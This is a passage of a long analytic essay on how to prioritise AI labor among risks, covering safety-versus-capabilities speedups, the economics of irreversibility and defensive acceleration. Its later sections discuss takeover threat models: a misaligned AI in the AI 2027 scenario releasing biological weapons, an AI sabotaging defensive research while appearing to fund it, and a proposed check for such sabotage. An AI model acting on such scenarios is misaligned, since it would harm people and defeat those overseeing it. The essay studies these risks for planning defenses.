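The weighted average was 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. Making AI systems more efficient to train and run scored 7.09, and alignment theory, which relies on insight and is very hard to check, scored 4.04. Wehner treats only one capabilities area as an exception, improving the algorithms for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), because that work needs so much computing power.

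Wehner gives the most weight to feedback and to dependence on labor, and these two factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities research averages 7.5 for feedback against 3.4 for safety, but safety averages 8.1 for dependence on labor against 4.5 for capabilities. Capabilities research still scores higher overall, mostly because of insight, sabotage and company incentives. Safety would score higher if the weight on dependence on labor were a little more than twice as high, and reasonable people could disagree about the weight by that much.

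Wehner acknowledges that the forecast is uncertain. It took about a week to make, its scores combine Wehner's own judgments with ratings from three AI models, and the result is sensitive to the weights. The forecast also leaves out human bottlenecks and how easily many agents can share the work. If AI improves abruptly, it might speed up every area at nearly the same time, and the order would matter little.

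A commenter objected to the scores for task length, arguing that capabilities researchers can only test whether a new AI can do week-long tasks by spending weeks letting it try some, while many areas of alignment research could still proceed with tasks of minutes or hours. Wehner was willing to defer on this. But task length has a modest weight in the model, and even the most extreme scores would leave capabilities research ahead. The objection would change that result only if task length deserved much more weight, as the commenter seems to think it does.

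AI's contribution to research is already changing. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI researchers still complain about their agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. But the researchers said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Incentives can change too. Contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. The company linked the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

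The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has put a number on the lag, as part of a roadmap for AI companies written with Thomas Larsen. In one of his estimates, he assumes that

Safety speedup = (capabilities speedup)^0.6

When AI makes capabilities research labor 3 times as productive, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast. When it makes that labor 15 times as productive, safety research goes 5.1 times as fast. Safety research keeps accelerating but falls further behind, as the ratio of the capabilities speedup to the safety speedup grows from 1.6 to 3. Under this formula, a tenfold speedup in safety would come only with a 46-fold speedup in capabilities.

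The exponent is an educated guess. Greenblatt expects a smaller speedup for safety because its basic concepts are less clear and its results are harder to verify. But he thinks extra labor probably counts for more in safety, where computing power is less of a constraint, and he is very uncertain about the whole estimate. In *My picture of the present in AI*, from early 2026, he put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. The formula then gives a speedup of 1.3 times for safety, and a lag of that size would be hard to notice.

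If the formula is even roughly right, Barak's fixed share of computing power for safety would not keep safety research on pace with capabilities research. At the 15-fold stage, safety would need about three times its usual share of the labor to keep the old balance between the two, assuming output rises in proportion to labor. It would probably need more, because extra agents interfere with one another's work.

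### What to start before AI can help

Cotra asks what people should do if they learn that AI has automated AI research and that radical superintelligence may be 6 to 18 months away. The answer depends heavily on how good AI is by then at everything besides AI research. A system could be very good at training its successor but mediocre at designing an air filter or negotiating with a ministry. Cotra concludes that people should do now what AI will be worst at later, such as stockpiling protective equipment. Wehner similarly suggests that human researchers concentrate on concepts and threat models and leave most of the engineering to the AI systems that will soon do it well.

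However, AI that excels at AI research can fill the gaps in its own skills. If it is poor at virology, it can gather virology data, design training tasks and produce a model that is better at the subject. Human effort spent now on work that AI does badly might then be wasted.

The reply works for missing skills as long as there is some way to tell good work from bad. It works less well for alignment theory or political judgment, where AI is weak because there is no reliable signal of quality. It does not work for missing physical supplies, since even a superb virology model cannot provide masks that nobody stockpiled. Retraining would also use up part of a window that may last only months. Cotra's advice is therefore strongest for physical stocks, factories and agreements, and weaker for research skills that AI lacks this year.

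The table applies the three tests to four portfolios, each putting most of its labor on one risk. The entries are rough judgments about typical tasks, and they vary as much within a portfolio as between portfolios. Agents have the clearest advantage in finding software flaws and in alignment experiments with measurable results. A planner who expects structural disruption first should probably send people and money early and use agents mainly for analysis and drafting.

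| Portfolio aimed at | Can people check success quickly? | Does it need physical building or human consent? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Usually for software flaws; slowly for vaccines and other medical defenses | Software owners must install fixes; pandemic defenses need factories, trials and regulators | Days to months for most software; months to years for pandemic defenses |
| Weight theft | Partly: a test attack can reveal a hole but cannot prove that none remain | Some secure hardware and buildings, and staff who accept stricter rules | Weeks for software changes; years for new hardware |
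| Structural disruption | Rarely: the effects of a policy can take years to appear | Consent at nearly every step | Usually years |
| Misalignment | Often for measured experiments; rarely for theory or hidden goals | Little building beyond computing power, but developers must adopt the results | Days to months for experiments; unknown for theory |

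## Irreversibility as a reason to put one risk ahead of another

A planner may know which risk will arrive first and how much AI labor can do about it, yet hesitate to prioritize it because a later risk would do damage that nobody could repair. The damage from one risk can last much longer than the damage from another, even if both are equally bad in the year they strike. How much that difference should count depends on what "irreversible" means, and people use the word in several senses.

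### What counts as irreversible

A loss is irreversible if later effort cannot undo it. The definition needs a time span and some limit on cost, since a cleared forest may grow back in three centuries, and people could perhaps hurry it along if they spent enough. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, thought that very slow or very expensive restoration was reason enough for extra care, even where it was technically possible. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a simple formula keeps it apart from severity:

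Expected loss = p × d × T

Here p is the chance that the danger strikes, d is the damage it does per year, and T is the number of years the damage lasts. Severity is d, and an irreversible loss has a very large T. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but as Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) pointed out, it doesn't call for special precautions. A two-week failure of a country's power grid is severe, but most of the damage is over within a month. Sunstein's earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible harms and catastrophic harms.

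Economists also call an investment irreversible when the investor can't get the money back. This sunk cost comes from the protective work, not from the danger. Sunstein gives advertising as an example, and the OECD gives equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. Labor used to prepare for a pandemic that never comes can't be recovered, however severe the pandemic would have been. For AI labor, this loss is fairly small. The computing time is gone, but agents that patched software today can run alignment experiments tomorrow, whereas a vaccine factory is hard to use for anything else.

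Losses also differ in what people can still do afterward. Some are temporary, such as a recession. Others, such as the extinction of a species, are permanent but leave people able to deal with everything else. The worst take away people's ability to respond. If a regime or a machine leaves people unable to investigate, organize or correct mistakes, T becomes very long for that loss and every later one, because nobody can repair anything. Only this last kind closes the window permanently. A catastrophe that wrecks data centers may close it for some years, after which people can rebuild.

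### Two invented risks

Suppose risk A has a 20% chance of destroying 10 units of value a year for 5 years, and risk B has a 2% chance of destroying 10 units a year permanently. A's expected loss is 0.2 × 10 × 5, or 10 units. B's expected loss depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Over 50 years it is also 10 units, but over 500 years it is 100. A politician who looks only 5 years ahead would put it at 1 unit and worry about A.

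The comparison depends on how permanent B is. If people have a 2% chance each year of finding a way back, the damage lasts 50 years on average, and B's expected loss stays at about 10 units no matter how far ahead the planner looks. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, the damage lasts 500 years on average and the expected loss is 100 units. The case for putting B first may therefore depend on which of these rates is closer to the truth, and nobody can measure the chance of recovery from an event that has never happened. Discounting the future also reduces B's expected loss. At any discount rate above about 2.1% a year, A is the larger risk even if B's damage never ends.

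Even over 500 years, the labor need not go to B. If a month of AI labor could either halve A or cut B by a twentieth, it would save 5 units either way.

### Keeping choices open while learning

In the formula, irreversibility matters only because it makes a loss last longer. In 1974, economists found another reason to care about it, which applies when people expect to know more later. The best-known version is in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Sunstein's retelling, officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it in ten years. If they log it, they can't use anything they learn about its worth in those ten years to reverse the decision. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping the choice open while learning continues. Fisher later listed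 three conditions for it: people are uncertain about costs and benefits, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its average and calculate as though the average were certain. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

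A hypothetical case shows the mistake. A laboratory is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it could never take back. Publishing now brings 4 units of benefit this year. There is a 70% chance that the model is harmless, in which case the published weights bring 20 more units of benefit from next year. Otherwise the model makes some attack easy, and the published weights do 30 units of harm from next year. The laboratory could instead wait a year and run tests that might show which kind of model it has.

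| Choice | Model is harmless (70%) | Model is dangerous (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 24 | −26 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait, learn which it is, publish only if harmless | 20 | 0 | 14 |

A planner who works with averages compares 9 with 5 and publishes now. But the real alternative is worth 14, because the laboratory can keep a dangerous model to itself. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who has waited:

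Quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

Here it is 14 − 5, or 9 units. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes this from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used in investment theory, which is the net gain from waiting. The net gain here is 14 − 9, or 5 units, because the laboratory gives up the first year's benefit by waiting.

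Whether the laboratory should wait a year before publishing depends on how accurate its tests are. If they never flag a harmless model as dangerous but catch fewer than about 44% of dangerous ones, the laboratory should publish at once, because it would learn too little from waiting.

Quasi-option value, the value of keeping choices open while learning more, is a reason to give extra weight to work against dangers that would end people's choices. It is largest when people are about to learn a lot, and rapidly growing AI research labor could make the next few years such a time. But the learning only helps if it comes before the decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects hard-to-reverse decisions to arrive in quick succession, and quotes Robert F. Kennedy's belief that if officials had been forced to decide within 24 hours during the Cuban missile crisis, they would have taken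 a quite different and much riskier course.

### When the prospect of learning does not favor caution

It seems obvious that someone who expects better information should keep more options open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that this isn't always right. In the model, a person makes a first choice x₁, receives a signal about the future, makes another choice, and finally learns the truth. Epstein compared people who are equally uncertain at the start and differ only in how informative the signal will be. Let J(x₁, ξ) be the best result the person can expect after the signal, where ξ is the set of probabilities they then believe. The result concerns the slope of J, meaning how much J rises with a little more x₁:

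- If the slope is convex in ξ (it curves upward as beliefs change), a more informative signal raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If the slope is concave in ξ, a more informative signal lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, the best x₁ can move either way.

Suppose a planner can pave farmland but never unpave it, and let x₁ be the amount of farmland left intact. The slope is then convex, so the prospect of better information means paving less now. The expected answer also holds when the choice is all-or-nothing and acting now fixes everything later.

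Spending is irreversible in the relevant sense, because money spent this year is gone, but a person who will soon know more about investment returns does not always spend less now. Epstein found that the effect depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike gambles over a share of their wealth. The prospect of better information makes the person save more if relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1. Better information makes savings more useful, but it also makes the person better off later, which leaves less reason to save now.

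The same could be true of protective work. A government that expects to learn from next year's AI which dangers are real has a reason to save resources until then. It also has a reason to be less cautious now, since it will be better protected later. Economic theory doesn't show which reason is stronger in general.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher defended the usual advice in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). They measured caution by how close the first choice is to the one that would leave the most freedom later. They noted that Epstein's condition guarantees a result when it holds, but its failure does not prove that learning favors less caution. They argued that the effect holds whenever today's choice matters later only by limiting later options, and that the exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice.

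Losing control of AI resembles Epstein's all-or-nothing case, on which everyone in this dispute agrees. Deciding how much of a computing budget to spend this year is much more like saving. So the economics supports preventing an irreversible loss more clearly than it supports spending slowly.

### Irreversible losses on every side

Sunstein objects that every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Somebody who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Irreversibility in this sense applies equally to acting and to waiting, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

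Fisher and Krutilla had already answered part of this. They agreed that nobody can change a past decision, but said people can often correct its consequences. A manufacturer who makes too many goods one month can make fewer the next, while one who builds too large a factory is stuck with it. Their example was the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. Congress has protected them, and could repeal the protection if the country desperately needed the energy. If a power company drew off the hot water instead, the pressure underground would fall until the geysers stopped, and no later law could restart them. Both choices give something up, but protecting the geysers still allows the country to use the energy later.

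A rule to "avoid the irreversible" does not help when both choices risk serious and lasting harm, because it would forbid both. Sunstein's example is a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels and builds nuclear plants, which carry permanent dangers of their own. AI safety measures can present the same problem. A long pause might lead to deaths that faster medical research would have prevented, and strict secrecy against weight theft might help a few insiders take power unobserved.

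Sunstein still judged that paying to keep options open is a distinct and plausible reason for precaution, provided people weigh the losses on all sides. On that basis he favored greater investment in cutting emissions. He also described another sense of irreversibility, the loss of something unique that money can't replace, as when people mourn a lost species. That is surely part of what people fear about human extinction. But as Sunstein recognized, this sense supports a way of thinking about the problem rather than any particular policy, so a planner can't use it to decide how many agents to assign.

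### Bostrom's case for ranking existential risks first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further than the economists. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He argued that people who want the most total wellbeing and are neutral about risk should make reducing such risks "priority number one, two, three and four." His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

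The argument depends on T. Humanity could last an extremely long time and spread far beyond Earth, so a permanent loss destroys vastly more than any loss people recover from. In the invented example, risk B has an expected loss of 200,000 units over a million years, against A's 10. B would still be far worse if its probability were a thousandth as large. If the distant future is given equal weight, almost any reduction in B is worth more than eliminating A completely.

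MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept the equal weight and reject the rule. They split the value of an action x into two parts:

EVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it, and b marks the baseline in which nobody does anything useful. The expression (Pₓ − P_b)K_b is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which is the only gain Maxipok counts. The rest is the gain from making a surviving world better.

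In one example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is worth 100 units, the lower extinction risk adds 1 unit and the authoritarian control subtracts 5. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, even though it makes the future worth 4 units less.

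Bostrom's rule would still be nearly right if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless. Bostrom said the concept of existential risk is most useful in that situation. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide so neatly. For example, different groups might control different parts of space, and the future's total value would then depend on how much of space was used well.

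Among the four AI risks, this disagreement matters mainly for structural disruption, which could lock in unjust laws or a lopsided division of power without any event that people would call a catastrophe. A planner following Maxipok would assign no labor to preventing that. The disagreement matters less for a stable global dictatorship or a takeover by misaligned AI, because MacAskill and Assadi count both as existential catastrophes even if everybody lives.

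### Four hard cases

Leaked weights cannot be recalled, because anyone may have copied them. But the harm fades as better models appear and the leaked one becomes outdated. The LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023 now give attackers almost nothing that they couldn't get elsewhere. An irreversible leak therefore need not cause lasting harm, and T is roughly how long the stolen model stays dangerous. The exception is when a thief uses the model during that time to do something that can't be undone, which makes the harm from the theft permanent too.

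A pandemic that society recovers from ranks above leaked weights, because much of its damage never fades, but far below a pandemic that nobody survives. The deaths are final, and for the families no recovery makes up for them. Fisher and Krutilla made a similar distinction about wildlife. The death of one animal is irreversible but the population continues, while the death of the last breeding pair also destroys the information needed to bring the species back. A pandemic that kills 2% of humanity would be horrifying, but the survivors could still rebuild laboratories, elect governments and prepare for the next one.

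How long an entrenched dictatorship lasts is the least certain of the four. Dictators have always died, and their soldiers and officials have sometimes deserted them. AI could weaken both limits. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a dictator who seizes power for 10 years and uses that time to find ways to stay in power for 20 more. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can) arrives within those 20 years, the dictator could use it to enforce the regime's rule. Digital enforcers can copy themselves, store backups and reload an original version to check that their goals haven't changed. So a dictatorship that looks temporary may become permanent if artificial general intelligence arrives while it is in power.

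Some doubt that anything short of extinction has effects that last so long, and expect the effects of even world wars and global dictatorships to fade eventually. Forethought replies that a lasting lock-in of values or power this century is at least as likely as extinction. That is a judgment, but the harm doesn't need to last forever for the risk to outrank a recoverable pandemic. In the two-risk example, a yearly chance of recovery well under 2% was enough.

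A takeover by misaligned AI ranks highest for irreversibility. People under a human dictator may still find allies among those who run the regime, whereas an AI that had disempowered everyone would need nobody's cooperation and would have strong reasons to prevent a reversal. It might keep some people alive and comfortable, which would make the loss less severe but no easier to undo. The difference from dictatorship is not large, though, because a dictator with obedient AI could be nearly as hard to remove, and people might recover from a minor AI takeover if they caught it early.

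### Whether irreversibility should override order of arrival

People who would put the irreversible risk first can argue that if planners neglect a recoverable danger, the world suffers, but later labor, probably much more of it, helps to repair the damage. Planners who neglect a permanent danger lose whatever that later labor could have done. The plentiful labor that makes matching attractive is useful only while people still control it. On this view, its owners should use early labor to protect that control before turning to the nearest danger.

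The opposing case applies the matching argument to permanent losses too. It compares how much of each risk would remain after later labor, weighted by how much that danger would destroy. Suppose, in the survival model, that the earlier danger would destroy only a tenth as much of the future's value as the later, permanent one, and that people could carry on afterward. Matching then breaks even at about 34 units of later labor, up from about 11. Irreversibility makes a large difference, but with 40 units to come, the early labor should still go to the earlier danger.

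Recoverable disasters can also lead to permanent ones. A frightened public might hand emergency powers to a leader who never gives them back, or governments recovering from a cyberattack might rush a poorly tested AI system into their defenses. Estimates of permanence are also easy to abuse, because anyone who wants resources for a favorite danger can claim that its harm would last forever and count a million years of losses. Even sincere planners may not know what would help. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that people can try to reduce AI risk either by slowing development or by pressing on to solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous, and that nobody knows which is right.

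The case against always putting the irreversible risk first is stronger as a general rule, because it gives irreversibility full weight and also accounts for what later labor will do. Putting that risk first is convincing when it is about as close as the recoverable one, or when protection against it takes so long that work has to start now. Agents should stop working on pandemic defenses if their owners have good evidence that a system able to seize control could exist within the year. They should probably stay if the same system is five years away and the next three years will bring much better tools for controlling it.

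## The argument for defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect relative to technologies that harm. An air filter, for example, protects the people in a room from an engineered virus whether a terrorist, a government or a misaligned AI released it. A planner who can't tell which danger will come first could assign AI agents to this kind of protection, since it would help against several of them. Supporters add that anyone can start without waiting for governments to agree.

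### From Bostrom to Sandbrink

In 2002, Bostrom proposed more generally that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. He called this principle differential technological development. He later conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. If that is even roughly true, a ban only postpones a dangerous invention, but people can still influence what else exists by the time it arrives.

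Inventions could have come in a different order. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that there was no obvious reason long sea voyages had to come before vaccines, and that the reverse order would have spared the Americas their massive epidemics. He traces the strategy back to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to besieged cities to make aggression impractical.

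Sandberg also looked at past attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and a single authority decides. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions, such as when the technology is cheap and portable. None of the bans he studied was fully effective. By these tests, AI would be hard to ban. The data centers that train the strongest models are large and visible, but many companies and countries want those models, and a finished model is easy to copy.

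Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's principle into advice for research funders and regulators. They recommend speeding up safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. A defensive technology protects people from the harm, and a substitute does the same job with less danger. In AI, alignment research is a safety technology and patching public software is a defensive one. D/acc concentrates on defensive technologies, whereas making AI itself safe is a large part of Carlsmith's safety loop.

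The principle is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. They offered the principle as one consideration among several, to be used alongside wider governance of new technology.

### What Buterin added

The name d/acc comes from Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers try to keep any one party from controlling it. The essay partly responds to effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology in general. Buterin shares much of the movement's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as the speed.

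He divides defensive technology into four fields. Large-scale physical defense includes infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains break. He thinks such breakdowns would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defense includes air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, and vaccines that local facilities can make quickly. Cyber defense covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as the theft of a digital wallet. Info defense covers cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, such as misleading political claims. One example of info defense is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that favors corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

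A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained the name by asking what would go wrong without part of it. Without "defensive," people would spread powerful technology widely while attacks remained easy. This would create a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently.

"Decentralized" means that the protection doesn't depend on a central authority, which can abuse its power or be wrong. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Air filters and open vaccine recipes are useful even when the authorities are mistaken.

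"Democratic" is about who decides. It favors tools that help large groups reach decisions, and it counts against plans that give a small group great power and trust it to use that power well. Buterin's social media polls on this were small, and his followers aren't representative of the public, but majorities in all nine polls preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolize it.

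These parts support each other. Buterin thinks Switzerland has succeeded in leaving so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it easy to defend, which reduces the need for a strong central government. He wants technology to make other places easier to defend, so that they need less central power too.

The argument for defensive acceleration is that some technologies favor defense, that people can make them arrive sooner, that they protect against any attacker, and that nobody needs a global agreement to begin. Critics have objected to each of these claims.

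### Whether technology can favor defense

Many protective tools also help attackers. An agent that finds software flaws is useful both to the company that will fix them and to the criminal who will exploit them. Buterin admits that people can't classify every technology neatly and that the same technology may play different roles at different times. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that operate only when someone is using them for defense. Air filters come close because they can't infect anyone. Flaw-finding agents can help either side, so who gets them first and how thoroughly each side uses them matter a great deal.

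Attackers have another advantage, which is that they need to find only one hole while defenders have to close them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the size of this advantage can depend on how much both sides invest. One of their measures of the balance is

R(D) = D / A(D)

The ratio R is D/A(D), where D is the defender's investment and A(D) is the smallest investment that would give an attacker a chosen level of success against it. A higher R means an easier attack. If $1 million of defense forces the attacker to spend $3 million, R is one third. An earlier definition treated the ratio as fixed, so $2 million of defense would force the attacker to spend $6 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let it change as D grows. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, rising investment on both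 sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest illustration is a border wall. An army can go around a wall that covers half the border, so paying for the other half makes the wall far more than twice as effective. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940.

The same thing could happen with software. In an invented example, a program has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equal effort. With 100 units of effort, each side has an even chance of finding any particular flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds by finding at least one that the defender missed. If p is each side's chance of finding a given flaw, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20.

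| Effort on each side | Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 72% |
| 100 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2% |

In the last row, even unlimited effort would give the attacker only about a 2% chance of success, because almost nothing remains to find. The attacker's advantage from needing only one success is therefore huge in the middle of the range but almost gone by the end.

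AI labor increases the effort of both attackers and defenders, so it may make software less safe before making it much safer. A defender who increases effort early can avoid most of the less safe period. If the defender is already putting in 1,000 units of effort when the attacker reaches 100, the attack succeeds only about 1% of the time.

The example assumes a fixed program, but programmers keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Buterin expects this to continue in ordinary software, but thinks developers could make the most critical systems nearly free of flaws. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably doesn't follow it, although defense against drone swarms may.

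### Changing the order of arrival

AI labor makes it easier to change how soon a technology arrives, because a company can move agents from one field to another much faster than it can retrain people. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for using this flexibility to speed up AI applications that help people understand what is coming, reach agreements, or deal with a particular risk.

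Epistemic tools, Forethought's term for applications that aid understanding, include systems that forecast new technologies and check facts. Coordination tools include negotiating agents that can search a very large number of possible deals without revealing either side's secrets. AI inspectors could also verify a treaty without leaking what they saw. Risk-targeted tools automate alignment research, improve information security or monitor for dangerous pathogens.

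A planner can choose risk-targeted tools to match the danger expected first. Epistemic and coordination tools are worth building in almost any order of risks. But Forethought warns that a small group might use coordination tools to take power and keep it, and that a tool for making binding commitments could make threats more credible. Anyone who expects structural disruption first should be careful about which coordination tools to speed up.

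Planners can accelerate a tool by collecting examples of good work to train it on, writing tests of its performance, building software around existing models, or making the tool easier to adopt. They can also persuade the people who control computing power to devote it to the tool. This method should become more important as AI does more of the research.

Companies will build the most profitable tools anyway, so Forethought expects that outside effort may speed those up by only weeks or a few months. For tools that the market neglects, the speedup might be many months or even years. Even a small speedup could put a defense in place before the danger it protects against arrives.

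The value of that reversal depends on when the danger is greatest. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 24 and the defense in month 26, and each unprotected month carries a 2% chance of disaster. Bringing the defense forward by three months closes the gap and removes about 4 percentage points of risk. If the defense were instead due in month 48, bringing it forward by three months would leave a 21-month gap but still remove about 3.8 points. Getting the defense first therefore has no special value when the danger is the same every month, but it is very valuable when most of the danger comes at the start, for example because attackers are already waiting for the capability.

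Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers whether such efforts might achieve nothing. Private investment might soon have produced the same tool anyway, and a better model can make specialized work obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Forethought replies that a brief lead can still be valuable at a critical time, and that good data sets remain useful after any one model is replaced.

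The work may also speed up AI in general. A negotiation tool probably wouldn't have much of this effect, but methods for automating one kind of research can help automate others. Agents that automate alignment research could therefore shorten the time available to prepare for the risks they are meant to reduce. This drawback doesn't rule the work out, but planners should subtract it from the benefit.

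### Whether defenses would stop a superintelligence

Vaccines and software patches protect against criminals and governments in the same way, but it is much less clear that they would protect against an AI far more capable than people. The most detailed exchange on this question concerns AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030, and drones kill most of the survivors.

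In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they were, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and aging by 2029. His rough guesses are that cleaner air would cut disease transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold cut. Where nobody is immune, each measles case infects perhaps 12 to 18 others, so this would be about enough to stop measles from spreading. The calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that the defenses reach nearly everyone and that their effects multiply.

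But the defenses wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage it from attacking.

Buterin names three conditions for such defenses to work. Consensus-1 must not control every local security force, must not be able to disable every country's defenses by hacking them at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on choices people make over the next few years.

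He is more hopeful about hacking than most experts. He expects that once strong agents for finding flaws are widely available, developers will find the bugs before they release the code. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't secure the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

He wants people to have AI assistants that help them resist persuasion, are loyal to them, and are only slightly less capable than the persuader. Since few people could get one in time, he would settle for protecting politicians, officials and other key decision-makers.

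Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the scenario's bad ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal assistants don't exist. The only systems able to design the best defenses are misaligned. They could make a show of funding many protective projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Secure computers wouldn't be enough either, since a country like France would still face an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies.

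Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with aligned AI could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack, but he feared that a rival six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected making AI safe to delay a careful company by more than three months.

Another commenter, Tom Davidson, thought a six-month lag was tolerable because the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build. He also suggested a check for sabotage in which human experts and an AI system would each list the 50 most promising defenses. If the AI left out a great idea that the experts had found, the omission would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would ever agree on what the omission meant. Davidson granted that the company probably wouldn't make the effort.

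Kokotajlo's argument about that scenario is stronger than Buterin's. Superintelligence might well be able to write secure code, as Buterin says, but it won't protect people unless some of it is aligned with their interests. Defending against misaligned AI through d/acc therefore depends on alignment research and can't replace it.

The reply is much weaker against defenses that people build earlier. Today's systems are less able to sabotage the work unnoticed, and a filter installed in 2027 will still clean the air in 2030, whoever controls the leading AI. Planners who want protection from a future superintelligence should therefore build it during the window and prefer physical defenses that nobody can disable remotely.

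Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic specifically when one developer gets far ahead, and that strong opposition to open-weight models is therefore riskier. Kokotajlo agrees. This affects work on weight theft, because labor spent keeping every capable model secret could weaken the defenders that d/acc relies on. Neither of them argues for letting criminals steal the newest model, and Buterin doesn't want to speed up the most advanced AI just because it is open.

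### Acting without an agreement

One reason Forethought gives for concentrating on acceleration is that speeding up a technology takes only one successful developer, while slowing it down requires nearly everyone's cooperation. If one company holds back, another can take its place, but a company that wants to build a better pathogen detector can start on its own. It will also face less opposition, because hardly anyone objects to better defenses.

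A defense still has to reach the people it protects. Suppose owners in the software example install only nine of every ten fixes. With 1,000 units of effort on each side, the attacker's chance of success rises from 2% to 88%. Finding more flaws would then be nearly useless, and the agents should work on making fixes easier to install.

Many defenses don't exist when people first need them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, asked in the comments on Kokotajlo's post why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He also noted that even Covid didn't lead to massive investment in defenses against the next disaster.

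Buterin concedes that people could not deploy many of his proposals quickly today. He argues, however, that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings. That is a fair reply to AI 2027, but it is little help to a planner who expects an engineered pandemic in 2027, before any such construction.

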